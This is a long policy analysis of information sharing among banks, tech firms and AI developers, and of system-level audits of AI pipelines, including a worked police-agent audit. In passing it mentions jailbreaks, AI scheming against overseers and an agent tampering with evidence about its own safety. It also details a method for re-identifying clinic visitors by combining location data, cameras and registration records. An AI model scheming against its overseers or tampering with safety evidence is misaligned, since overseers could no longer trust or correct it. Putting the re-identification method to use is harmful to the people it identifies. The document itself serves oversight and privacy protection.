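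Singapore's central bank, MAS, launched COSMIC, a platform for banks to share customer information, in April 2024. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*, banks may use it only against financial crime, and can request customer information from one another or volunteer it. COSMIC initially targeted the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Fintech News Singapore reports that the platform has led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports and close a "significant number" of suspicious accounts.

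These results encouraged MAS to announce that it would expand COSMIC to more major banks and more kinds of crime over two years, as Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) explains. But closing an account doesn't establish that the customer did anything wrong. Judging COSMIC requires knowing how many of the reports led investigators to a crime and how many of the closures were mistakes.

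The Dutch scheme, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands, was more ambitious. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank set it up in a country where criminals launder an estimated €16 billion a year (AML Intelligence, 2023). In July 2024 the banks decided to wind it down because its model was incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The Dutch parliament and data protection authority had also objected on privacy grounds.

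The project closed because of a legal obstacle, so its closure is little evidence of whether joint monitoring detects crime. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) suggests that the EU's new rules leave more room for other partnerships to share information. Eelco Heinen, as Dutch finance minister, has said he wants to reopen the discussion. "We have to dare to choose," he wrote, because the country could not have strict enforcement, full privacy and less regulation all at once (NL Times).

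### Lantern

An adult might approach a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and demand money through a payment service. The game company sees only a friendly chat, and the payment company sees only a small transfer. Lantern, a programme launched by the industry group Tech Coalition in 2023, lets such companies exchange *signals*, which are information that may help another member find the same person or material.

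By the end of 2025, 28 technology companies and three financial institutions had enrolled in Lantern, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Eight of them, including Zoom and OnlyFans, were not yet contributing regularly. Members shared 983,602 signals that year. About 58% were web addresses and 38% were *hashes*, short codes calculated from files so that a company can recognise a copy. Fewer than 1% were pieces of account information, so members mostly shared information about material rather than named people.

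Lantern's signals contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 17,778 pieces of content and 27,646 web addresses in 2025. This is better evidence of use than the bank schemes offer, but the trend is hard to interpret. The Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2024* put the 2024 figure at 100,000 accounts, so the number fell by more than two-thirds even though members shared nearly a million signals in 2025. Offenders may have moved elsewhere, the signals may have been less useful, or companies may have counted differently. The totals also don't show how many accounts the companies would have found anyway, or how many they closed by mistake.

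### Orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem. Many check orders for dangerous material, but a customer can divide a purchase among several suppliers, none of which sees the others' orders. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues tested the industry's screening, with the FBI's approval, by ordering pieces of a historical pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, 36 of which filled the orders.

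The test revealed weak screening at individual companies, a problem that sharing order information alone would not fix. Biosecurity researchers therefore propose both that governments make screening compulsory and that suppliers use a common system that could compare orders without showing one company's customers to another.

### What AI developers share

The main channel between leading AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement covering three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out:

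- *Vulnerabilities* include "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and information about who might be responsible.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models and detecting misuse. The Forum keeps the subjects narrow so that the right teams get information they can act on, but these limits exclude much of the misuse that crosses company boundaries. The dating-app network, for instance, used ordinary model abilities to deceive people, which does not clearly fit any of the three subjects. No face search engine or people-search site belongs to the Forum, so its members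 could not have linked the steps of I-XRAY.

Evidence that the agreement works comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself, which reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Neither document gives the number of attacks stopped or accounts closed, so outsiders have less evidence to judge the agreement by than they have for Lantern.

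In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that three members were using the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which a rival trains its model on their models' outputs without permission. A rival that spreads its requests over several companies and many accounts may look to each company like many ordinary customers. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that the necessary information is "distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors". Yet Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reported that, because of antitrust concerns, members had discussed only how to identify distillation, not how to counter it.

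The Forum's membership is another limit, because it includes neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up. The Forum has said it intends to try sharing with other frontier developers. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes NVIDIA, announced plans for a separate Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

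### Sharing with the US government

Meserole (2026) told Congress in June that many frontier developers also share information voluntarily with US agencies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISI leads a taskforce on national security risks from AI that included experts from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The taskforce tests models, so it may learn what a model can do without learning what customers have connected to it.

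The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a dedicated centre where companies and agencies could share information about AI security threats. In February 2026, officials were still working out how to avoid duplicating private schemes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security has created a new forum for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, but it lacks the liability protection its predecessor gave participants (Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*).

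Companies that share information about conventional cyberattacks have firmer legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them do so without violating antitrust law, but it doesn't cover many of the newer risks from AI. The protection lasts only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and industry groups want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

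### The antitrust objection

Competitors who exchange information about customers can also learn about one another's prices, sales and plans. US antitrust law exists partly to stop them from using such knowledge to avoid competing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that could reveal prices or important business details (FDD (2026)). Private companies and states can still sue despite an agency's statement.

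A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect AI companies that share information about six kinds of risk, including distillation by China and three other countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. It would also need internal controls on other uses of the information, and the Justice Department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law. Just Security's article calls abuse "highly unlikely" under these safeguards, though its authors helped develop the proposal.

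The bill would also let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI if they notified the Justice Department first. This is far more contentious than warning a competitor about a stolen account. A lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). That month, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

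Congress could treat warnings about misuse separately from coordinated slowdowns. A list of stolen access keys reveals little about a company's prices, whereas an agreement to delay a product directly reduces what customers can buy. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors about coordinated slowdowns. One of the positions it offered them was that genuine, narrow safety cooperation can already be identified under existing law. That position is more convincing for warnings about misuse than for slowdowns, but company lawyers may still want written confirmation. Even if the bill passed, it would not cover information about an ordinary romance fraud or a stalker, because neither is among its six risks.

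### Privacy and wrongful exclusion

A customer wrongly suspected by one bank can usually go to another, but she may have nowhere to go if every major bank receives the same warning. Heinen described businesses and citizens who struggled to open accounts, and cases of discrimination, as banks applied the existing rules strictly. Those problems arose without joint monitoring, and he presents cooperation as part of the answer. Cooperation could help if the banks' combined information cleared people who look suspicious to one bank, but it could also make a single bank's prejudice harder to escape.

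An official Dutch paper on joint monitoring lists several safeguards (Dutch government):

- The system would replace names with codes and log its use.
- A person would have to be involved in decisions based on algorithms, and each bank would have to reach its own judgment instead of relying only on shared information.
- The national financial intelligence unit would have to approve the sharing of suspicious transactions, and banks could not pass the results on.

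The requirement for independent judgment is the most useful protection against wrongful exclusion. With two signs, a bank would have to look for further evidence about all 41 people before closing any of their accounts. The requirement would also make two banks less likely to treat each other's suspicion as proof. But a bank may still find it cheaper to close 41 accounts than to investigate them, especially if regulators punish banks for missing launderers and nobody punishes them for wrongful closures.

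COSMIC limits the intrusion at an earlier stage by allowing banks to share information only about customers who display red flags. MAS says this protects the legitimate majority of customers, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. But this means COSMIC will miss some people whose activity looks normal at every bank.

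The US matching act requires an agency to give people notice and a chance to reply before it cuts their benefits. The same protection for bank customers would help them correct mistakes, but a launderer who learns that banks are comparing his accounts can move the money. One compromise would be to let investigators work in secret for a limited time, then require a bank to hear from the customer before closing an account.

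### A detection database is also a connection

An organisation that collects warnings from many companies creates a new connection between them. It may be able to link a person's bank account, game profile and payment details even if none of the companies could do so alone. An employee could use that ability to follow a former partner, as police officers allegedly did with Flock's cameras. A government could also demand the records for a purpose the companies never agreed to, such as finding immigrants.

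Theft is another danger. The thief who took Drift's tokens reached hundreds of companies through one supplier, and a shared detection database could be just as attractive a target. Forum members exchange jailbreaks to help repair their models, but a thief could use any that still worked. Criminals who saw a list of warning signs could learn to avoid showing them.

Personal details can sometimes be recovered from their hashes. For example, a computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as nobody steals the key. A central operator can also protect the data by deleting old warnings, logging every search, and answering members' questions one at a time instead of giving them the whole database. But someone outside the operator would have to check those logs, or the database would have the same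 weakness as Flock's.

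## How a system-level audit would work

Shared warnings can expose a suspicious customer, but usually only after somebody has started using a dangerous combination of systems. A *system-level audit* could find the combination earlier, because it examines what a whole pipeline can do and what it actually does, across the organisations that supply it. Most proposals for auditing AI this way are still untested, but finance has more experience. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 firms how each would respond to the same crisis, and found that many were counting on loans that the others did not intend to make.

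### Cascade audits

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an employee who tells her company's mental health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. The company's server attaches a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. Together, these steps turn a moment of stress into a formal report. The paper uses the word *cascade* for the way components' effects build up as each changes what the next one receives.

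Most current audits are poorly suited to this case. Model audits test the model or vary only one component, such as a safety filter. Every part of the chatbot could pass such an audit. Application audits test the finished product, usually without looking inside. They might reveal the needless report, but not whether the database, the classifier or the crisis plan caused it, or which company should fix it.

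Neumann and Singh suggest research directions, including tracking data between components and testing different configurations. They don't offer a finished procedure or report a trial, but their suggestions imply a fairly clear method. The auditor would need a list of the components and who controls each one, along with records of what passes between them. She would then follow a request through the chain and note what each component adds, removes or rewrites.

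Next she would change one thing at a time while keeping the whole chain running. For example, she could send the chatbot the same complaint with and without the messages about deadlines. If the classifier reports a crisis only when it sees the messages, the problem lies in the link between the database and the classifier. The audit would produce a map of such effects, showing which organisation could change each one.

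A system-level audit works best when the chain of connected systems stays the same. An agent that chooses its tools as it goes may build a different chain for each request, so the auditor would have to test a range of likely chains and would still miss some.

### Component safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppliers of parts for cars, trains and industrial equipment often have to make part of this argument before they know which product the part will go into. They therefore state the conditions under which the part is safe, and the customer checks that its product meets them. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, proposed that frontier AI developers do the same. A developer would supply:

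- the assumptions behind its safety claim, and what the customer must do to keep them true;
- an analysis of how the model can fail or come under attack, and how likely this is;
- test results for an identified version of the model, which customers can use to judge how capable an adversary their own controls must withstand.

The proposal came out of a 12-week role-play. Four researchers, supported by a team leader and the developer of the method, played the safety experts and decision-maker at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work beside people. RobotCorp wanted to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it. The team tried to reuse that case.

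Google DeepMind's argument didn't transfer to RobotCorp because it was made for use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model. It also dealt only with severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Even if the argument was correct, it could have allowed a hundred times more damage than RobotCorp would accept. It also had unresolved weaknesses, some of which Google DeepMind had pointed out itself.

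The team responded by narrowing the decision to cover only a coding agent. It also expanded the system under review to include the robots and the code-checking process. It asked whether to invest in more controls, rather than whether to approve the agent. Its draft safety claim was valid for three months, and a new version of the model would lose permission to add code until the team had checked that version.

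Because RobotCorp is invented and the team had little real evidence, the exercise shows that one published case was hard to reuse, but not that component cases make products safer. Still, an auditor could check a written assumption. For example, if a data broker states that buyers must not identify the people in its records, the auditor can test whether a buyer's system identifies them.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that would combine such claims automatically. Each claim records a property, a test score, the evidence and the conditions of the test. A digital fingerprint ties the claim to one exact version of a component, so nobody can reuse an old result for a new version. A prototype blocked deployments that broke a safety policy.

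The difficulty lies in the rules for combining claims, because software can't take a joint effect into account until somebody discovers it. In one of Zhao's examples, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the pair receives the lower score as a cautious estimate. But if a camera and a database each score a perfect 1 for protecting strangers' identities, because neither can identify anyone alone, the same rule would give the pair a 1 even if together they could identify everybody.

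### STPA

Engineers have a method for looking for such effects. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) for systems such as aircraft, in which an accident can happen although no part has broken. The analyst starts with a description of the system and help from the people who run it, then takes four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and the boundary of the system.
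2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each instruction and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask of each instruction whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late.
4. Work out how each dangerous instruction could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

In the chatbot's case, one instruction is "file a report", which is dangerous if the server gives it when an employee is merely tired. This could happen because the classifier processes her late-night messages and nobody asks her what she meant. The audit might therefore require a trained person to speak to her before the server files anything.

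STPA can uncover this problem even if no component is faulty and no one has estimated how likely the problem is. But the analyst can examine only the instructions she has put in the diagram, and a large system may have thousands. Barrett and colleagues mention an STPA of a coding agent as an example of an analysis that may be too complex for a decision-maker to follow personally. A chief executive would probably have to rely on the technology chief, who relies on the engineers.

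An STPA also has to lead to tests, but there is little agreement on what these should be. *Controlling interactions between components*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, tells developers to identify and manage unsafe interactions between components that each meet their own requirements, but its entry on how to demonstrate this reads only "To be determined."

### A worked audit

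Suppose a contractor builds an AI agent for a crime analyst in a city's police department. The agent uses a language model through the model developer's API. It can search the city's licence plate cameras and a data broker's feed of phone locations, which labels each phone with a number instead of a name. The department wants the agent to find cars and witnesses near shootings. Every supplier has passed a component review.

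The auditor first decides what the audit will cover. She includes everything the agent can reach, whether or not the city bought it. The contracts cover the agent, the model, the cameras and the feed, but the agent works through the analyst's account, which also gives it access to the state's vehicle registration records. The auditor includes neighbouring cities' cameras if the agent can search them. She excludes the broker's other customers, because nothing passes between them and the agent. She writes down what she has left out and why.

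She then maps the data and permissions, recording for each component what the agent can read, change and export, and who can see the results. The map shows that the agent saves its reports in a folder shared with 60 detectives, and that the location feed covers the city's clinics, where a local law forbids plate cameras.

The next job is to list what the components must not be able to do together. The auditor shouldn't decide this alone, and neither should the police. She asks the city council, its lawyers and groups whose members might become targets. They agree on three forbidden capabilities:

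- naming people who visited a clinic, a place of worship or a protest;
- following a named person without an open case;
- giving results to an agency that could not lawfully run the search itself.

The first may be possible even though the phones have no names attached and the clinics have no cameras, because people often drive home with their phones. The agent could take a phone that was at a clinic, see which cameras it passed later, and list the cars that passed at the same moments. Suppose 30 cars pass the first camera in the same minute as the phone, and each later camera rules out nine in ten of the remaining wrong cars. On average, about three wrong cars would remain after two cameras, 0.3 after three and 0.03 after four. The agent could then look up the owner's name in the registration records.

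The auditor must test this without identifying any real patients. Twenty volunteers drive to an office that stands in for a clinic, carrying phones whose locations they have agreed to share. The contractor makes a copy of the system with no connection to the outside. The copy contains the volunteers' records, hidden among records of invented people and traffic. The auditor keeps her notes and logs where the agent can't reach them because, as Barrett and colleagues warn, an agent inside an organisation could interfere with the evidence about its own safety.

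She gives the agent an ordinary request to find possible witnesses near the office, then an explicit request to name the visitors. She repeats the tests with one component missing each time. Suppose the explicit request gives these results:

| Components available | Volunteers correctly named (of 20) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 10 minutes |
| No plate cameras | 9 | 10 minutes |
| No location feed | 0 | – |
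| No registration records | 0 | – |
| No agent or model (an analyst does the work) | 14 | 2 days |

Removing the cameras doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can still search the registration records for the address where a phone spends the night. The location feed and the registration records are therefore a minimal unsafe set for a patient analyst. The cameras improve the results, and the agent saves time. An auditor who concentrated on the cameras, the most visible part of the system, would have missed this.

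The auditor also compares each supplier's assumptions with what happens in practice, and gives every problem an owner:

| Component | Supplier's assumption | What the auditor finds | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location feed | Buyers don't identify phone owners | The agent can name them | Police department |
| Registration records | Staff look up one vehicle at a time | The agent can run hundreds of address searches an hour | State licensing agency |
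| Plate cameras | An officer enters a case number for each search | The agent reuses the last case number | Camera company |
| Language model | A person checks claims about individuals | Reports go straight to the shared folder | Contractor |

The owner of a problem must be a single organisation that can fix it, and it gets a deadline. The licensing agency can switch off address searches for the agent, and the camera company can reject repeated case numbers. The police department owns the first problem because it chose to connect the feed. If an owner misses its deadline, the city disconnects the component.

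Finally, the auditor defines which changes require a fresh audit. These include any new source of data about people, any new power to export data or act on it, and access for another organisation. Adding a feed of card payments would require a fresh audit, but adding a weather service would not. A new version of the model requires only repeating the tests, unless the results change. The approval expires after a year even if nothing changes, much as US matching agreements lapse after 18 months.

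### Who could order the audit

As a customer, the city could commission the audit and require test accounts, documents and cooperation in its contracts. That should work with the contractor and perhaps the camera company, but a large model developer may refuse to change its standard terms for one city. The auditor can then still test the model through the ordinary API, though she won't learn what the developer knows about the model's weaknesses. The council should choose the auditor, because the police may not welcome the findings.

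The state licensing agency sells nothing to the city, so the city has no contract to use as leverage. The agency might agree to help because the audit concerns misuse of its own records. If it doesn't, someone with authority over both the city and the agency would have to step in.

US regulators have only part of this authority. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to report on their practices without suspecting them of breaking the law, and it used this power on nine data brokers in 2012. It could send similar orders to the broker, the camera company and the model developer, but it generally has no power over a police department or a state agency.

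A state legislature could close the gap by letting an independent auditor examine any system the police use, including components that private companies supply. Washington's 2026 law on plate readers falls well short of this because it doesn't require anyone to test what police cameras can do when combined with a broker's data.

None of these routes would cover I-XRAY. An audit needs a known deployer who can supply the system for testing, and the students built theirs without asking anyone for permission.

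### The Bank of England's exercise

The Bank of England has dealt with a similar problem of access. A financial firm can test whether it would survive a crisis, but the result depends on what other firms do, and they don't share their plans. In June 2023 the Bank launched an exercise involving many firms, which it calls the first of its kind in the world. According to the Bank of England (2024), about 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and *clearing houses*, which stand between buyers and sellers. Together they accounted for more than 60% of trading in *gilts* (UK government bonds).

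The Bank gave everyone the same scenario, in which a geopolitical shock drives down bond prices and a medium-sized hedge fund collapses over ten working days. The scenario specified about 40 prices and other market measures day by day. The Bank wanted it to be more sudden and more persistent than recent crises, but based most of the price movements on real ones.

In the first round, each firm reported what it would do and what it expected from others. The Bank checked the answers, added them up, and looked for expectations that did not match. It also talked to about 20 firms outside the exercise. In the second round, it told firms about the mismatches and made the scenario worse to reflect their combined actions. The firms then reconsidered their plans.

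The clearest mismatch concerned *repo*, a form of short-term borrowing secured on bonds. If prices fell, pension schemes, insurers and funds would have to provide about £94 billion in extra security for their trades. Many expected to borrow more through repo if they needed cash. Banks would renew existing loans for almost all of these participants, but would lend more to fewer than 20% of them. The banks had the money to lend more but held back because they worried about which customers might fail. This was prudent for each bank, but it made the customers' plans unworkable.

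A second effect passed through several kinds of firm. Funds that help pension schemes manage changes in interest rates would ask the schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion to restore the funds' safety buffers. The schemes would raise much of this by selling investments, which would force corporate bond funds to sell about £7 billion of assets. Banks were prepared to absorb only about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. With other firms selling too, the market could suddenly run out of buyers. Larger buffers had made the interest-rate funds safer, but refilling them quickly put pressure on the corporate bond market.

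Firms generally overestimated how much extra collateral clearing houses would demand, according to the Banque de France and Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026). After the exercise, participants revised their assumptions about one another and improved their own tests. The Bank of England also used the results in a discussion paper on reforming the gilt repo market.

Firms were predicting their own behaviour, and people may act differently when they are losing real money. The results were also soon out of date. Firms based their answers on their positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds as a group were net lenders in the gilt repo market. By the time the Bank published its report in November 2024, 17 months after the launch, the funds had become large net borrowers.

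The two rounds would suit the city's system. The auditor could privately ask each supplier what it expects the others to do. The broker might answer that the police never try to name phone owners, while the police might answer that the broker removes visits to clinics. Each organisation's belief makes its own conduct look safe. Before anyone runs a test, comparing the answers would show that both beliefs are wrong.

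However, the Bank had advantages an AI auditor would lack. It worked with the regulators of banks, investment firms and pensions, so many participants already had a supervisor among the organisers. The firms also stood to lose money if the system failed. A broker loses little when somebody identifies a patient at a clinic, so it has less reason to volunteer.

Financial authorities have continued to use the method. French authorities launched an exercise in October 2025, and the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* has 46 voluntary participants, with a final report due in 2027. But the Banque de France and the Bank of England acknowledge that voluntary exercises can leave out important firms. Participants may also check their answers less carefully than they would for a compulsory return.

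### Illinois and other frontier audits

Illinois will require AI safety audits from 1 January 2028, but each audit will cover only one company. Every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the state's AI safety act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material departures from the act, explain them and recommend improvements.

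The auditor could check whether a developer assessed catastrophic risks the way it promised. If the developer had promised to consider what its model can do with outside tools, the auditor could also ask for evidence that it did. But the audit requirement doesn't give the auditor access to the developer's customers or their other suppliers. In the city's case, the auditor could examine the model developer's documents without learning about the location feed.

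The full report also stays largely private. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and send redacted copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to DLA Piper (2026), the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. The public will learn whether an auditor found a problem, but may not learn enough to tell whether the same problem affects other companies.

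A New York bill, as published by the State Senate, has the same scope. It would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to assess the developer's compliance with its own safety framework. Members of Congress from both parties have also released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that deals with independent audits.

The research proposals go further. Neumann and Singh's audits would follow a system from one organisation to the next. Barrett and colleagues' component cases would pass safety information between companies, but a customer that couldn't inspect the evidence would have to trust the developer's account. Neither proposal specifies who could force an unwilling supplier to take part.

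### Boundaries, secrets, cost and change

An auditor can start from a forbidden capability and include only the components that might contribute to it. This responds to the most basic objection to a system-level audit, that AI systems have no natural boundary. Neumann and Singh observe that one organisation's component can be another's whole application, and the city's agent depends indirectly on hundreds of companies. The Bank of England limited its scope in a similar way when it concentrated on a few markets and the firms most active in them. An auditor who does this may overlook a danger that nobody put on the list of forbidden capabilities.

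Suppliers will also want to protect their trade secrets. This is less of a problem for the tests in the worked audit, because they depend on what the components do rather than how they work inside. Where the auditor needs internal documents, the city could follow the Illinois act, which lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to read the documents on site. In the Bank's current exercise, only findings about the whole system will become public, according to the Alternative Credit Council, an industry group. That may reassure firms, but a city's residents need to know more than that an unnamed supplier has a problem. The city could publish each finding, its owner and its deadline, but withhold details that would help someone repeat the test.

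A stronger objection is that there may be too few qualified auditors. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that the auditing profession cannot feasibly meet even the Illinois requirement. Latham & Watkins also expects a shortage, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. A system-level audit would need people who understand cameras, data brokers and policing as well.

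Suppose the city's audit takes five people six weeks, or 30 person-weeks. Repeating it in 1,000 cities would take 30,000 person-weeks, which is more than 600 years of work for one person. But if the cities all buy the same agent and connect it to the same suppliers, one full audit could serve them all. A two-day check in each of the other 999 would add about 400 person-weeks. The check would need to cover what the local accounts can access, since the most dangerous connection in the worked example did not appear in any contract.

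Any audit goes out of date when systems change quickly, as the Bank found with the hedge funds. The Banque de France and Bank of England describe a partial solution, in which authorities build computer models of the financial system that they can run quickly and often, and correct them using slower exercises with real firms. Similarly, the city could keep the sealed copy and rerun the auditor's tests automatically after every update. It would need a full audit only when somebody added data or permissions. This wouldn't work if the agent could find and connect new tools by itself, so the city would have to limit it to an approved list of tools.

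### The auditor's own data

An auditor who copied every component's records into one place would create the system the audit is meant to prevent. The collected records would carry the same risk of theft and misuse as a shared detection database.

The example audit avoids most of this danger by using volunteers and invented records. The broker keeps the real location data, and the state keeps the real registrations. When the audit ends, the contractor deletes the test data, and an outside witness confirms the deletion. If the city keeps the sealed copy for later tests, that copy should contain only invented people.

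Invented records make the results less certain, though. Real drivers share cars, leave phones at home and follow one another along the same roads every morning. If the invented traffic lacks these complications, the auditor may overestimate how easily the agent can match a phone to a car. She could make it more realistic by asking the broker and the camera company for totals, such as the number of cars passing each camera in a minute, which would not show her anyone's movements.

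The report is also sensitive, because it explains which components to combine and how well the combination works. Neumann and Singh raise a related concern that publishing a model's hidden safety instructions could help attackers get around them. An auditor can limit who sees the method, but each owner needs to know enough to fix its part. For example, the camera company needs to know about the repeated case numbers but not the address searches.

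### Restricting one component instead

The city could have avoided the audit by refusing to buy the location feed. Without the feed, the agent names none of the volunteers, whichever model it uses. A ban on police purchases of such data would be easier to enforce than a rule about every possible combination of systems, because an inspector could look for an invoice. The proposed Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act takes roughly this approach to federal agencies.

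However, a ban would also stop the police from using the feed to find witnesses to a shooting. Restricting a connection may interfere less with police work. If the licensing agency blocked address searches from the agent, officers could still look up a plate after a crash. The agent could still identify visitors through the cameras unless the city stopped it from comparing camera records with the phone data. An analyst could still make the comparisons by hand, but at two days for 20 people, she would need 100 working days to name 1,000 visitors. These restrictions would therefore do much more to prevent mass identification than to protect one person whom an officer was determined to find.

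The case for restricting a component is strongest when the harm is severe and the component is hard to replace. Audits make more sense when a component has many good uses and the danger depends on how it is connected. A restriction also has to target the right component. Removing the cameras, which might well have drawn the public's anger, would have reduced the number of people the agent could name only from 14 to 9. If audits in several cities gave similar results, a legislature could restrict the connection between location data and registration records everywhere, and later audits could check that the restriction was being followed.
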